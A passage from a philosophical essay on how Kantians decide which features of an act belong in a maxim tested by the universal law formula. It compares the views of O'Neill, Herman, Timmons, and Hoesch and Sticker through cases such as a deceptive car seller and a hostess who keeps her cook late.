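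The other difficulty is that the situation exists before the act does. The water is poisonous before the man touches the pump. O'Neill gives little weight to the ability to read a situation correctly, which she regards as a spectator's skill and associates with "moral connoisseurship". The reviewer disagrees and adapts a case from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A man wants to treat his rather undignified daughter-in-law with real respect instead of stiff courtesy. Before he invites her to lunch, he has to imagine how the invitation will sound to her and what might embarrass her. He is reading the situation in order to decide what to do. The man at the pump likewise has to see that the water will kill the people in the house, and that this matters more than the level of the tank, before his principle of not killing can affect what he does.

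## The view that moral training supplies the description

In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Barbara Herman argues that people learn as they grow up which features of a situation call for moral thought, and that they rely on this learning when they put a maxim into words. She calls what they have learned the rules of moral salience. Most people at the pump would see that the poison mattered without using the universal law test, and Herman thinks Kantians should not expect the test to show them this.

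### What the rules do

A rule of moral salience marks a kind of act or circumstance as needing moral attention. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) gives these rules the form "x is morally salient", where x might be lying, stealing or helping someone. *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity* (Formosa, 2021) quotes Herman as saying that people acquire these rules "as elements in a moral education".

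Children need examples as well as rules. A boy truthfully tells his mother that he went to the library, but leaves out that he spent most of the afternoon in an amusement arcade. She tells him this was a kind of lie. After enough corrections like that, he can recognise a misleading truth for himself. Kant thought people could acquire this sort of judgement only through practice. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (Dunn, 2026) retells Kant's example of a doctor who knows what typhoid is but cannot recognise it in a patient. Another rule would not help the doctor, because he would need judgement to apply that rule too.

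Suppose a woman is selling her car and knows its brakes are failing. The buyer is nineteen and has never owned a car. He asks whether it runs well, and she could truthfully answer that it started on the first try that morning. It is a Thursday, the car is green and he has brought cash.

If she was brought up well, she notices that he is asking because he can't judge for himself, that her answer would make him think the car was sound, and that he could be hurt. She doesn't think about the colour or the day. If she gave that answer, her maxim would be "When a buyer relies on me to tell him about a dangerous fault, I will mislead him, to get a better price." It fails in the same way as the lying promise, because buyers would stop believing what sellers told them about faults.

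A seller without this training might know all the same facts, including the state of the brakes. He would write, "When someone asks about my car, I will mention something good about it, to get a better price." Most sellers already do this and it still helps them sell cars, so his maxim passes. Like the indifferent pumper, he leaves out the danger because he doesn't see it as part of what he is doing, not because he wants the maxim to pass.

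According to Vaccarino Bremner, Herman says that the rules of moral salience are "not themselves moral rules". The rule about deception makes the seller aware that misleading the buyer needs a justification, but it doesn't determine what she should say to him. The universal law test then assesses her justification. The rules also vary with culture and education, whereas Kant thought that moral requirements hold for every rational being. Only people who use cash machines, for example, need to learn not to look over a stranger's shoulder at one. Training in the rules also doesn't make anyone honest, since a skilled swindler notices that the buyer is relying on him and takes advantage of it.

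### Shoelaces, needles and green paint

Tsu argues that no list of rules could cover everything that matters, because almost anything can matter in some setting. The colour of a man's shoelaces matters if he has promised his girlfriend that he will wear the yellow ones on their date. Even the fact that it is Tuesday, an irrelevant detail in the borrower's maxim, matters if a friend who died saving your life has his funeral that day.

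Herman could reply that she needs no rule about shoelaces because the rule about promises covers them. Tsu answers that a man can be fully committed to keeping his promises and still fail to notice the colour of his laces after a long day at work. This is true, but it shows only that people sometimes fail to apply a rule they have learned. When his girlfriend reminds him, he knows why the laces matter, whereas the borrower could give no such reason for mentioning Tuesday.

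Tsu also points out that the rules have exceptions. Nobody needs to think twice about lying in a game of bluff, and he says that the pain a nurse causes when taking blood is not particularly salient either. Herman accepts that there are exceptions, because rules that guide ordinary people "cannot be very complex". Tsu concludes that the rules often just summarise what people already see, and that people see it because they share a way of life.

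He seems right about the game, but the needle is a weaker example. In *Duty and Deontology*, a lecture published in 2024, Herman describes a dentist who warns the patient when something will hurt and offers to numb the area. The patient has already agreed to the treatment, and it would hurt just as much if the dentist worked in silence, but the talking gives the patient a say in how it goes. Pain that is entirely permissible can still need attention, which is all that a rule of moral salience requires.

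Dunn objects that Herman's rules pick out features of the circumstances, whereas practical judgement is about the possible action itself. We often start with a specific action in mind and look for the maxim it would fall under. The seller may already have thought of saying "It started first time" when she asks herself what she would be doing by saying it. This describes well how people deliberate, but it hardly counts against Herman, whose definition covers features of proposed actions as well as circumstances.

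Formosa thinks that Herman relies too much on rules and too little on emotion. As he reads Kant, someone who has not cultivated sympathy may fail to notice in time that another person is suffering. The seller might well notice the buyer's nervousness before any rule occurs to her. Herman could accept this and include the training of feelings in a moral upbringing. Formosa also discusses the opposite fault, which Kant found in the "fantastically virtuous" person who treats nothing as morally indifferent. If the seller worried whether she had been candid enough about the green paint, her training would have failed in this second way.

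### Presumptions instead of verdicts

Herman also changes what the test is for. In "Moral Deliberation and the Derivation of Duties", an essay in the 1993 book, she applies it to a kind of act done for a kind of reason, such as deceiving people for one's own advantage, instead of to the maxim of a single act. If that maxim fails, we learn that one's own advantage does not justify deceit. This creates a presumption against deceiving people for that sort of reason, but the facts of a particular case may rebut it.

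The seller can now reason in three steps:

1. She recognises, thanks to her upbringing, that her answer would deceive the buyer.
2. She knows that there is a presumption against deceiving people for her own advantage.
3. She looks for a fact that would rebut it, and finds only that she would like more money, which is the kind of reason the test has already rejected.

She should therefore tell him about the brakes. Parfit's German civilian also deceives people, but he does so to help Jews escape, and that purpose can rebut any presumption against his lie, whether or not such lies would still work if everyone told them.

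This gives Herman a simple answer to over-specific maxims. The man who plans to lie to Flitcraft can keep the name and the date in his maxim, but he is still deceiving someone to get money, and neither detail helps to justify that. It no longer matters that hardly anyone else could act on his maxim.

The agent's sincerity does not matter either. The man who takes his younger brother's wages was a difficult case for O'Neill because he sincerely holds his narrow maxim. On Herman's approach, he is using fear to take another person's money for his own benefit. He would have to explain why that is acceptable when the other person is his brother, and he has no explanation.

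The presumptions cannot be more reliable than the test that produces them. The test handles deceit well, but Kantians still disagree about how, or whether, it rules out killing for one's own advantage. Anyone who doubts the arguments that it does will also doubt the presumption against killing.

It is also hard to say which facts rebut a presumption. The father who lies to a lender so that he can feed his children is not acting simply for his own advantage. The presumption requires him to justify the lie, but does not settle whether his children's hunger is enough. That depends on why deceiving the lender is wrong. If it is wrong because it keeps the lender from deciding what happens to his own money, then however hungry the children are, the father has still wronged him.

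### What the duties are for

Herman later expands on this in *Moral Literacy* (1997), a pair of lectures at Stanford that present moral competence as a learned skill, like reading. Someone who can name and date the great operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Similarly, a seller who could recite a rule against deception but didn't see that it applied to her answer would not be morally literate. Ameriks (2022) points out in his review of Herman's *The Moral Habitat* (2021) that it builds on her earlier books.

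*Duty and Deontology* draws on that book. In the lecture, a duty is a connected set of instructions for deliberating, all of which protect some part of people's capacity to act and to take responsibility for what they do. The strictest instructions rule out certain options before deliberation starts. If a fallen branch is blocking the road, a driver may consider the quickest way to move it, including sawing it up, but he must not think that way about a man lying in the road. Herman says that lives and limbs are "not available for advantage calculations". Other parts of the same duty leave more room for choice, for example about looking after one's health or accepting the risks of a sport.

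The idea of a presumption against certain reasons survives here in a new form. But the agent no longer relies only on learned rules to know what to notice, because the point of the duty also guides her. Herman uses the making of promises as an example. Suppose a man is about to promise a friend a lift to hospital, and there is a small chance that his old car won't start. If the point of promising is to secure cooperation, his main concern should be to get there, and to make it up to his friend if he can't. If the point is to give another person some authority over what one does, making it up to the friend afterwards is not as good as keeping the promise, and the man should also mention the car now so that his friend can decide whether to rely on him.

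So two people who disagree about what promises are for may describe the same promise differently, and one of them may leave out the car. Herman would have to settle their disagreement by arguing about the value of promising, because the universal law test rules out false promises on either view.

### People the training leaves out

A white woman in Alabama in the 1950s is giving a dinner on Christmas Eve. She would be mortified if she slighted a guest. Her parents taught her to notice when a guest has nobody to talk to, but not to notice that her black cook has children waiting at home and would lose her job if she refused to stay until midnight. Her maxim is "When I have guests, I will keep the cook late, so that the evening goes well." It passes Kant's test, because everyone who employs a cook could act on it and their evenings would still go well.

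She has applied the rules she learned without tailoring the maxim or being careless about morality, and those rules led her to leave out the person she is wronging. The most serious objection to Herman's view is that, if upbringing supplies the descriptions, a society can train its members to overlook some people, and their treatment of those people will then pass the universal law test.

Herman does not deny that this happens. In *Moral Literacy*, she says that upbringing largely determines what people are like as moral agents, and that some of the values they grow up with come from unjust institutions. She makes a similar complaint about David Hume, who thought that moral judgement begins with the motives we find pleasing and that shared standards then correct it. If those standards approve of donating to the United Way, a large American charity, but not of giving change to a beggar, people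 will find explanations for the difference. Herman says that some of these explanations will rationalise distinctions that serve power, wealth or status. The hostess's rules are open to the same complaint, so something other than her society must be able to correct them.

Herman's answer appeals to what Kant calls the "fact of reason" in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Kant means that we are aware of being bound by the moral law without having inferred it from anything else. Vaccarino Bremner explains that, for Herman, this awareness also makes us conscious of ourselves as moral agents and of the conditions under which human beings can act. The rules of moral salience should direct our attention to those conditions in others as well as ourselves. Tsu says that a feature belongs among the rules if it bears on treating people as ends, as the Formula of Humanity requires.

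On this view the hostess's rules are mistaken, not merely different from ours, because they hide the fact that the cook is an agent with plans of her own. The hostess's own behaviour is evidence of that fact. She gives the cook instructions, trusts her with the keys and blames her when the gravy burns, though she would not blame a stove. Since she treats the cook as a responsible person whenever something goes wrong, she could come to see that it is inconsistent to forget this when the cook wants to go home.

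But the hostess might not come to see it. Vaccarino Bremner cites the philosopher Charles Mills on how racism affects the way people apply principles such as the Formula of Humanity. The hostess may sincerely agree that every person is an end, and add that the cook is like one of the family and loves Christmas at the house. The rules are wrong by Herman's standard, but the people who most need that standard learned to apply it through the same upbringing that taught them the rules.

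Vaccarino Bremner has some sympathy with Herman's reading but finds too little support for it in Kant's text. Kant introduces the fact of reason in an argument that leads directly to the Formula of Universal Law, which he calls there the "Fundamental Law of Pure Practical Reason". He marks no transition between the two, so by "moral law" he may just mean that formula. If so, Herman has grounded the rules in the same formula that could not determine how to describe the maxims it tests.

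This is a fair point about Kant, but it weakens Herman's idea only to a limited extent. Even if Kant meant something narrower, a Kantian could still say that people who know themselves to be agents have reason to notice what other agents need. She would have to defend that claim herself instead of citing the *Critique of Practical Reason* for it.

### Revising the maxim

Vaccarino Bremner agrees with Herman that noticing what matters is part of moral reasoning, whereas O'Neill treats it as a spectator's concern. But she bases her account on a different book, the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where Kant distinguishes two ways of relating a particular thing to a general idea. In determining judgement we already have the general idea and apply it to the thing, while in reflective judgement we have only the thing and must look for an idea that fits. In Dunn's example, someone who has the concept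 of a coffee mug can recognise one on the table, but when he first saw a mug he had to arrive at the concept by comparing it with other things.

Hannah Arendt had already looked to this part of Kant for help with ethics. She was struck that Adolf Eichmann believed he was acting on Kantian principles while he organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, and she wanted a kind of judgement that could deal with particular cases without applying general rules to them. Vaccarino Bremner thinks this gives up too much. On her reading, a case that fits none of our rules should lead us to make a better one.

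Her model is Kant's account of how we study nature. An investigator starts with the maxim that nature does nothing in vain. It is only a guide to inquiry, and experience may count against it. Using it to examine a living thing, he finds that the parts maintain one another, and explanations that treat the thing as a mere mechanism seem inadequate. He therefore adopts a more specific version of the maxim, which is to judge an organism as something in which every part is both an end and a means.

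Vaccarino Bremner thinks that moral maxims can develop in the same way. Suppose Marisol is having dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and she spends the evening talking excitedly about her new career opportunities. Her maxim is to share her good news with a friend, which passes the universal law test and seems to her part of friendship. Then she notices that Lamar is uncomfortable. "Sharing my news" no longer seems the right description of what she is doing, and she may decide that "bragging" is closer. She changes the subject. She has also learned that friendship requires her to take account of how her friend's life is going.

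Sometimes people lack the words for a better description. Vaccarino Bremner mentions a group of women at Cornell University who compared their experiences and decided to make a political issue of what they called sexual harassment. Before that, a woman who shouted at her boss might have said she was failing to control her temper. Afterwards, she could say she was fighting back against harassment, and this could change what she thought she ought to do. The example is encouraging because the better description came from the women who had lacked it.

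The account also has an advantage over views on which good moral perception depends entirely on upbringing. Those views don't explain how a person could use her moral sensitivity to find faults in that same sensitivity, which Herman calls the problem of new saliences. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Dancy's remark that "for us it is probably too late" to acquire the right sensitivity, and John McDowell's suggestion that someone badly brought up would need a "conversion". Marisol only needs to notice that something doesn't fit, which doesn't require a conversion.

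However, Marisol has to recognize Lamar's discomfort. If she had learned to regard unemployed people as resentful, she might take his silence for envy, which would fit her maxim. The hostess might put the cook's crying at the sink down to moodiness. Vaccarino Bremner says that moral ideas can guide perception, so that the idea of humanity, for instance, draws Marisol's attention to other people's feelings. This is plausible for Marisol, who already thinks of Lamar as an equal, but the hostess does not think of the cook that way.

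People can also revise a description for the worse. The woman who stops calling her anger a loss of temper and starts calling it self-defence is right if her boss was harassing her. A man who hits his wife can likewise stop calling it losing his temper and start calling it standing up for himself, and he may find the change just as liberating. Both have reconsidered their maxims in the light of particular facts. Vaccarino Bremner can say that the man is ignoring his wife's humanity, but then we are relying on the Formula of Humanity to decide which revision to accept.

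One safeguard is to ask the people affected. In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman argues that we should, where possible, talk to people whose interests our actions will affect, both before and during the action, and share decisions with them. Marisol could ask Lamar whether he would rather talk about something else. He might say he was glad of the distraction, in which case "bragging" was the wrong word. The hostess could ask the cook whether she minds staying late, but the cook may not dare to say that she does. Herman recognises that seriously sharing authority can mean giving up certain advantages beforehand, so the hostess would first have to make it safe for the cook to say no.

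## The view that a theory of moral relevance must come first

Herman needs the Formula of Humanity to show what is wrong with the hostess's upbringing, but she brings it in late, to correct rules that people have already learned, whereas Timmons starts with it. He thinks a Kantian should first settle what makes acts right or wrong, use that to work out which features of an act matter, and only then write a maxim and test it. On his view, the hostess has worded her maxim badly because it leaves out how she is treating her cook, even if nobody she knows could tell her so.

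### Criterion and decision procedure

According to Timmons, people want a moral theory to provide both a criterion, which explains what makes right acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do. The procedure must be reliable and simple enough for ordinary people to follow, but it need not mention what makes an act right. Litmus paper, similarly, is a good test for acid even though turning the paper red is not what makes a liquid acidic.

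Timmons illustrates the difference with utilitarianism. Suppose an act is right if it produces as much pleasure, on balance, as anything else the person could have done. People might be so bad at predicting pleasure that they would produce more of it by looking after their own interests. A utilitarian with good evidence of this could recommend an egoistic procedure and still hold a utilitarian criterion. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already argued that universal happiness could be the standard of right action without being the motive people should always act from.

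Timmons proposes that the Formula of Humanity is Kant's criterion and the Formula of Universal Law is his decision procedure. On this reading, an act is wrong because of what it does to someone's capacity for rational action, and its maxim's failure to universalize is a sign of this. He calls this the differential roles interpretation, and he also argues for it in *Significance and System*, his 2017 collection of essays.

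Timmons separates the two roles because being universalizable and respecting humanity don't seem to be the same property. If both formulas were criteria, Kant would have two ultimate explanations of why an act is right. But Kant says his formulas are "at bottom the same", and Duindam (2023) argues in *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative* that they all express a single principle. Timmons reads Kant's remark more loosely. He thinks the two ideas are so closely connected that the test, correctly applied, always agrees with the criterion, though he admits he has only sketched the connection.

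Timmons holds that the universal law test never fails when the maxim mentions everything morally relevant. But an avenger who resolves to kill his enemy out of hatred may have a maxim that leaves out nothing relevant, yet it passes the test on Korsgaard's reading. Describing maxims well therefore makes the test reliable only if the test gives the right results for well-described maxims.

Still, the division gives Timmons somewhere to look for those descriptions. An act utilitarian doesn't have the problem of relevant descriptions, because an act produces the same pleasure and pain however anyone describes it. He still has to decide which features of an act matter, and his criterion settles that. Kant's test can't be applied without a description, and Timmons thinks Kant's criterion should supply it.

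Timmons considers whether we could pick out the morally relevant features of an act with something less controversial than a moral theory. We can exclude proper names on formal grounds, since whether an act is right or wrong doesn't depend on which particular person did it. We can also exclude options the agent never had. If a man in a wheelchair could not have reached a drowning child, it doesn't count against him that someone able-bodied could have. But these rules exclude very little, and he agrees with Hare that picking out the relevant features is already a moral judgment.

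### Kant's catalogue of duties

The phrase "what an act does to humanity" is too vague to help anyone word a maxim. Timmons makes it more definite by asking what every fully rational human being would value. His answer is the capacity to set ends and act for reasons, above all reasons that don't depend on one's desires, together with the human abilities that support this capacity. Kant divides these into what we have as living beings, as rational beings who compare ourselves with others and want to be their equals, and as beings who can be held responsible for what we do.

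In the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant turns this into a list of duties. Gluttony and drunkenness damage us as living beings. Envy, ingratitude and malice are failures towards our equals, while lying, avarice and servility are failures to respect ourselves as moral beings. Timmons treats the list as a partial theory of relevance. Each of these words describes a kind of act, and we have such words because the descriptions matter so often. If one of them applies to what someone is about to do, it belongs in the maxim.

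Suppose a woman drove her neighbour to hospital every week while he was ill. Now she asks him to feed her cat for a few days, and he would rather not. He might write his maxim as "When someone asks me for a favour, I will say no if it is inconvenient, to keep my evenings free." But ingratitude is on Kant's list, so the neighbour has to mention the hospital trips. His maxim then becomes one of refusing small favours to people who have done a great deal for him. That is harder to will as a law, because he may be ill again, and people would have less reason to look after him if nobody returned a kindness.

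The list applies in the same way to the borrower who rigs his maxim of making a lying promise by adding a Tuesday and the lender's grey beard. Neither the day nor the beard affects anyone's capacity to act for reasons. His knowledge that he can't repay does, because it makes the promise a lie, and a lie manipulates the lender into a decision he would not otherwise make. So the day and the beard come out of the maxim and his inability to repay stays in, whereas asking what he would have done if a detail had been different threatened to remove all three.

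He doesn't treat the list as complete. Kant asks whether a person should economise on food in old age or already in youth, so age can matter to a maxim of thrift, though it is irrelevant to most other maxims. A date can matter too. If the lender's rent is due on Wednesday and he will lose his home without the money, the borrower must mention that, but should describe the act as taking the rent money, not as borrowing on a Tuesday.

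The catalogue fits this purpose less neatly than Timmons suggests. In the entry on lying, Kant treats it as a wrong that the liar does to himself, by throwing away his own dignity, and leaves aside the harm to other people. Timmons needs to explain how the lie wrongs the lender as well, and has to get that from the Formula of Humanity directly. He also notes that Kant does not derive the general duty to help others from the idea of humanity. Kant argues instead that I want others to help me, and that this wish can bind them only if my maxim qualifies as a universal law. For that duty, then, the catalogue depends on the test it is supposed to serve. This may not be a serious problem, since Timmons thinks that refusing to help also fails to promote people's rational agency, and he could derive the duty from that.

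The American philosopher Marcus Singer made a more serious complaint, calling the Formula of Humanity useless as a moral criterion. He thought we never reason from "this treats someone merely as a means" to "this is wrong". We first decide that the act is wrong and then say that it treats someone merely as a means. If that were always true, we could not use the formula to decide what to put in a maxim. Singer's complaint has some force against words such as "malice" and "servility", which we hardly ever apply to conduct we approve of. It has less force against lying, because we can tell that the borrower is deceiving the lender before we decide whether he may, and we can see how deception interferes with the lender's choice.

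Timmons accepts that his maxims have moral content before anyone tests them. He denies that this makes the procedure circular, because he never meant the universal law test to discover what is morally relevant. The maxims in Kant's own examples also have moral content before the test, since the borrower already describes his promise as one he knows he won't keep.

### One permissible maxim

Timmons wants a maxim to mention *all and only* the relevant features of the act and its circumstances. Hoesch and Sticker agree that it should mention only relevant features, but they don't require it to mention all of them. They begin with a rule from Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm that an act is permissible if and only if someone could do it on at least one permissible maxim.

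The person need not act on that maxim himself. Parfit's Egoist could have paid his debt on the maxim of paying what he owes, so the payment is permissible, though we can still criticise his policy. The rule is part of a wider defence of the universal law test. In *Kant's universal law formula revisited*, Nyholm observes that Kantians are increasingly abandoning that formula for the Formula of Humanity. Nyholm argues that their objections depend partly on misleading translations and on attention to only some of Kant's examples.

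As it stands, though, Pogge and Nyholm's rule permits every act, as Parfit pointed out. A mugger who robs anyone he can acts on a maxim that fails. But if tonight's victim is wearing odd socks and carrying a cactus, someone could have robbed her on the maxim of robbing people who fit that description. The mugger can will that maxim as a law, as Parfit's wallet thief could, because he is unlikely to fit the description himself. So at least one permissible maxim fits his act, and every act has enough incidental detail to supply a maxim like this. O'Neill could dismiss such a maxim because nobody acts on it, but Pogge and Nyholm's rule doesn't require anyone to act on it.

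Nyholm replies that maxims are by definition very general, so a maxim could never mention the cactus. Hoesch and Sticker have already rejected that reply with their case of the loan promised to a friend. They instead add a condition to the rule. A permissible maxim must be one we can will as a universal law, and it must also refer only to morally relevant features, which excludes the socks and the cactus.

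The view also has an odd consequence, which Hoesch and Sticker accept. Suppose someone resolves to help people in urgent need whenever he easily can and the moon orbits the earth. Everyone could follow this maxim, and many people would get help, but on this view it is impermissible because it mentions the moon. Hoesch and Sticker reply that we should wonder how committed he is to other people's welfare if his help depends on the moon's orbit. His helping is still permissible, since he could have done it on a better maxim.

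### Why "only" differs from "all"

If a maxim must include every relevant feature, each act has just one maxim, which amounts to a full description of what the person is doing and where. This is close to what Parfit wanted when he gave up testing policies. If a maxim must include only relevant features but can omit some of them, many maxims fit the same act, and some are general enough for a person to live by, so we can test policies as well as acts.

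Hoesch and Sticker show how this works with promises. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She can't will that everyone keep their promises unconditionally, because other people might then injure her to keep theirs. So she adds "as long as I do not violate anyone's right to physical integrity". But someone could still steal her van to keep a promise to help a friend move. If she excludes theft, she still has to consider insults, humiliation and serious harm to third parties. It begins to look as if she must describe her situation completely before she has a maxim she can will. The maxim would then include all the features of her situation instead of only the morally relevant ones.

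They avoid this with a general clause. The woman can will that people keep their promises as long as nothing else of moral importance is at stake. This maxim applies only on Saturdays when that condition holds. She can then extend it to cover promises that slightly disadvantage a third person. If her husband will have to eat lunch alone, she should still go and help under the extended maxim. She has good reason to will it, because she gains a lot from living among people who keep their promises and loses little by an occasional lonely lunch. The extended maxim covers many situations without fully describing any of them.

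If an agent leaves out the feature that would make his maxim fail the test, the maxim becomes broader and can then fail for being too general. Hoesch and Sticker consider someone who is pointing a gun at another person and tests the maxim "I move my finger if I am in the mood to do so!" This maxim doesn't mention the victim's death, but it covers anyone with a finger on a trigger. Anyone who willed it as a law would live in constant danger from other people's moods. The man at the pump would have the same problem with a maxim of filling tanks no matter what is in the water.

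This answer works when the bad cases are common enough to worry about. Suppose a man's maxim is to press the lift button whenever he wants to go upstairs. If everyone did that, he would gain great convenience at almost no risk, since he never goes into lift shafts. One morning he knows that the lift will crush an engineer in the shaft if he presses the button. He presses it anyway, and his act fits a maxim he could apparently will as a law.

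Hoesch and Sticker could reply that he has more reason to will the maxim with their general clause added. That is true, but the test would then require comparing maxims to find the one he has *most* reason to will. And once he adds the clause, the maxim applies only when nothing else relevant is at stake, so he has to check for everything relevant before he can use it. There is then little difference between "only" and "all" when we are judging a single act. Hoesch and Sticker more or less concede this, since they don't deny that full descriptions can give the right verdict on acts. They prefer their own rule because it can also be used to assess policies.

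### Agency or outcomes

The two proposals also differ on what makes a feature relevant. For Timmons, a feature matters if it bears on someone's rational agency, whereas for Hoesch and Sticker it matters if it affects whether we have reason to will that some state of affairs come about. If a woman could receive a benefit, for example, our reasons to want her to have it may depend on how badly off she is, whether others need or deserve it more, and whether she helped to create it, but they don't depend on her sex or race. Hoesch and Sticker therefore assume that we can judge some outcomes better than others before we apply any of Kant's formulas or consider duties.

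These accounts can disagree about what belongs in a maxim. If a man is about to drown some kittens, we surely have a reason to will that they not suffer, so on Hoesch and Sticker's account he must mention their suffering in his maxim. Kittens are not rational agents, so on Timmons's account their suffering matters only through its effect on human beings. Kant thought that cruelty to animals dulls a person's sympathy for other people, and Timmons could include the kittens' suffering for that reason, but that seems to be the wrong reason to include it.

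Hoesch and Sticker have a different difficulty, about whose reasons count. When they say that race is irrelevant, they must mean that it is irrelevant to the reasons anybody would have, because the white hotel owner in Parfit's example has selfish reasons to care about his guests' race. But when they run the test, they ask what I would have to fear if everyone acted on the maxim, which depends on my own interests.

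A thief can exploit this by resolving to rob people who are slightly richer than he is, inherited their money, once refused to help a stranger, have recently recovered from a serious illness and are supporting one elderly parent. Each of these facts makes some difference to how we should want money to be distributed, so he has mentioned only relevant features. The combination is about as rare as the cactus and the odd socks. He will probably never fit the description himself, so he can will the maxim as a law for the same reason the mugger could.

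Hoesch and Sticker could exclude the thief's maxim by requiring that he will the law impartially, without relying on the fact that he is the thief and not the victim. But then it would no longer matter how rarely anyone could act on the maxim. Timmons can handle this case better. His complete descriptions will often be just as rare, but he says that the test requires people to set aside their own desires and projects and look at the act impartially.

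### The work left for the test

Timmons asks whether his view makes the universal law test unnecessary. He agrees that a borrower who knows that his promise is a lie, and that lies interfere with other people's choices, can conclude that there is a presumption against it without imagining a world of lying borrowers. But Kant recommends the universal law formula for making moral judgments, and says that people like to quibble with strict duties and adapt them to their wishes. A borrower may accept that lies matter and still feel that his own case is special. When he imagines everyone in his position making the same promise, he can see that his plan works only because other borrowers are honest.

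Timmons also thinks that the test helps when some morally relevant features count for an act and others count against it. If a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, a lie would deceive the murderer but save the victim. The maxim has to mention both facts, and Timmons says that it can presumably be universalized. Korsgaard and Pruss disagree with each other about whether it can, because they disagree about whether murderers would still believe the lie if everyone told it. But Timmons wants the test to show whether the lie is consistent with respect for humanity, which seems to have nothing to do with how easily murderers are fooled.

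For Hoesch and Sticker, the test has to show which policies we can adopt. *Maxims and the Role of Moral Principles* (2021), which criticises Nyholm's defence of Kant, casts doubt on whether we need a universalization procedure even for this. Some maxims are clearly permissible, and others are so vague that we can judge them only by clarifying their central terms. "A small disadvantage" is one such term. If the lunch that the woman's husband will eat alone is his birthday lunch, she has to decide whether the disadvantage to him is still small, and imagining everyone keeping promises when this puts others at a small disadvantage doesn't help her. But she can ask how much she would put up with herself, when other people's promises spoil her plans, in order to live among people who keep their word. Applying Kant's list of duties or ranking outcomes would not require her to ask this.

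## Where the views part, with the same cases put to each

Putting the same five cases to each of the four views shows more exactly where they disagree. The critics are Anscombe, Parfit and Wood, who think that the formula cannot determine which descriptions to use. The other three columns follow O'Neill's 1975 account, Herman and Timmons. None of these philosophers discusses all five cases, so some entries extend a view to a case its defenders have not considered. The last case is the hostess who keeps her cook late on Christmas Eve and sincerely sees nothing wrong with it.

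| Case | The critics | Only the actual maxim counts | Moral training supplies the description | A theory of relevance comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying clockwork trains and never selling them | Fails, though harmless | Fails, unless we also test its contrary | Permitted: nothing here calls for moral thought | Permitted: it affects nobody's capacity to act for reasons |
| Playing tennis on Sunday to avoid a wait | Fails, or passes with a clause that also helps free riders | Passes: she really would switch if the courts filled up | Permitted: nothing here calls for moral thought | Permitted: it interferes with nobody's choices |
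| Lying to Flitcraft on August 21 | Passes as the liar words it | Fails: he would lie to other people on other days | Wrong: he is deceiving someone for gain | Wrong: the lie interferes with Flitcraft's choice, and the date is irrelevant |
| Killing for convenience | Doubtful, even when described accurately | Depends on what counts as a contradiction | Wrong, if the test can supply a presumption against it | Wrong by the Formula of Humanity, though the test may not agree |
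| The hostess and her cook | Passes | Passes: she decided rightly | Passes by the rules she learned, fails by corrected ones | Fails, once her maxim mentions how she treats the cook |

In nearly every row, the last two columns give verdicts that most people would accept. But the universal law test contributes nothing to those verdicts in the first two rows, because Herman and Timmons can permit the collector and the tennis player to act before applying it. Only the actual-maxim view condemns the lie to Flitcraft without a moral premise, since its verdict depends only on what the liar would do on another day. It permits the hostess's action for a similar reason, since the principle she actually acts on leaves out the cook.

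Killing for convenience is difficult for all four views. A better theory of how to describe maxims would not help, because the maxim "I will kill whoever is in my way, to get what I want" already includes everything important.

### Relevance without moral premises

Hare and the American philosopher David Lyons both argued that formal rules exclude only a few features of an act as morally irrelevant, and that nobody can say which of the others matter without relying on a moral view. Some of their contemporaries hoped to get further by examining the meaning of the word "moral". Timmons mentions Philippa Foot, who said that clasping and unclasping one's hands could not matter morally, and G. J. Warnock, who held that benefits and harms always do. Hare replied that even if such claims are true, they are not true because of what "moral" means. Someone who says that harm always matters is expressing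 a moral opinion, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

Hare's argument has three steps:

1. To call a feature of an act morally relevant is to say that it is a reason for or against some moral judgment.
2. To say that is to invoke a moral principle.
3. So we cannot first pick out the relevant features neutrally and only then begin to judge the act.

Once we start choosing features, he says, "we are already in the moral business". Lyons considered whether a general standard of relevance might exist apart from any particular moral principle, but thought that we could find one only by relying on a moral principle again. He advised looking at the content of whichever principle we are applying. That works well for a utilitarian, whose principle mentions pleasure and pain, but badly for the Formula of Universal Law, which mentions only maxims, willing and laws. Timmons therefore turns to the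 Formula of Humanity.

The second step of Hare's argument is open to doubt. Particularists, who deny that general principles can capture what matters morally, would say that the poison is a reason not to pump this water into this house, and that the reason doesn't have to rest on a principle. But they would still be making a moral judgment about the poison, so Hare's conclusion holds.

The argument also does not refute O'Neill's 1975 view, because she identifies the maxim to test from facts about the agent and needs no moral premises. But she then has to accept the hostess's maxim as it is.

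If the other views are right that we need moral premises, the test may look circular, since we would have to know right from wrong to find out right from wrong. Whether it is circular depends on how much we need to know beforehand. Milkman compares moral theory with logic, where a truth table can show mechanically whether a formula is a theorem. The method works only on well-formed formulas, but we can tell whether a formula is well formed from the arrangement of its symbols, before we know whether it is a theorem. Milkman says the ethical counterpart of a well-formed formula is a correctly described act. A moral decision procedure would take any such act and return "right", "wrong" or "permissible".

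The universal law test is circular if we must already know its verdict to recognise the correct description of a maxim. If we need some moral knowledge but less than the verdict, the test depends on that knowledge without being circular. For example, a borrower who writes "I will wrong the lender, to get his money" includes the verdict in his maxim. "I will tell the lender something false, to get his money" does not include it, even if he mentions the falsehood only because he thinks that lies matter.

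Timmons's view seems dependent in this sense and not circular. But Milkman argues that adding a criterion of relevance to Kant's formula makes universalizing either unworkable or redundant. He seems right about redundancy in simple cases like the lying promise, where Timmons admits that we can do without the test.

Timmons gives the test a larger role when relevant features conflict, but he concedes, following the philosopher Thomas Hill, that a complicated case may require testing a series of maxims. Someone then has to decide which maxims to include and what to do if some pass and others fail.

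To settle whether the test is redundant, we would need a case in which everyone agrees about the features of the single act but still has to universalize to reach a verdict. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, give the example of picking flowers in a public park to take home. Picking one bunch does no noticeable harm and deceives nobody, and people who object to it are likely to ask what would happen if everybody did it. Timmons could add "taking more than a fair share" to the relevant features, and the act would then be wrong without any test. But we may have worked out what a fair share is by imagining everyone picking flowers. Whether the test is redundant here too depends on whether we can work out fair shares in some other way.

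### Deciding and judging

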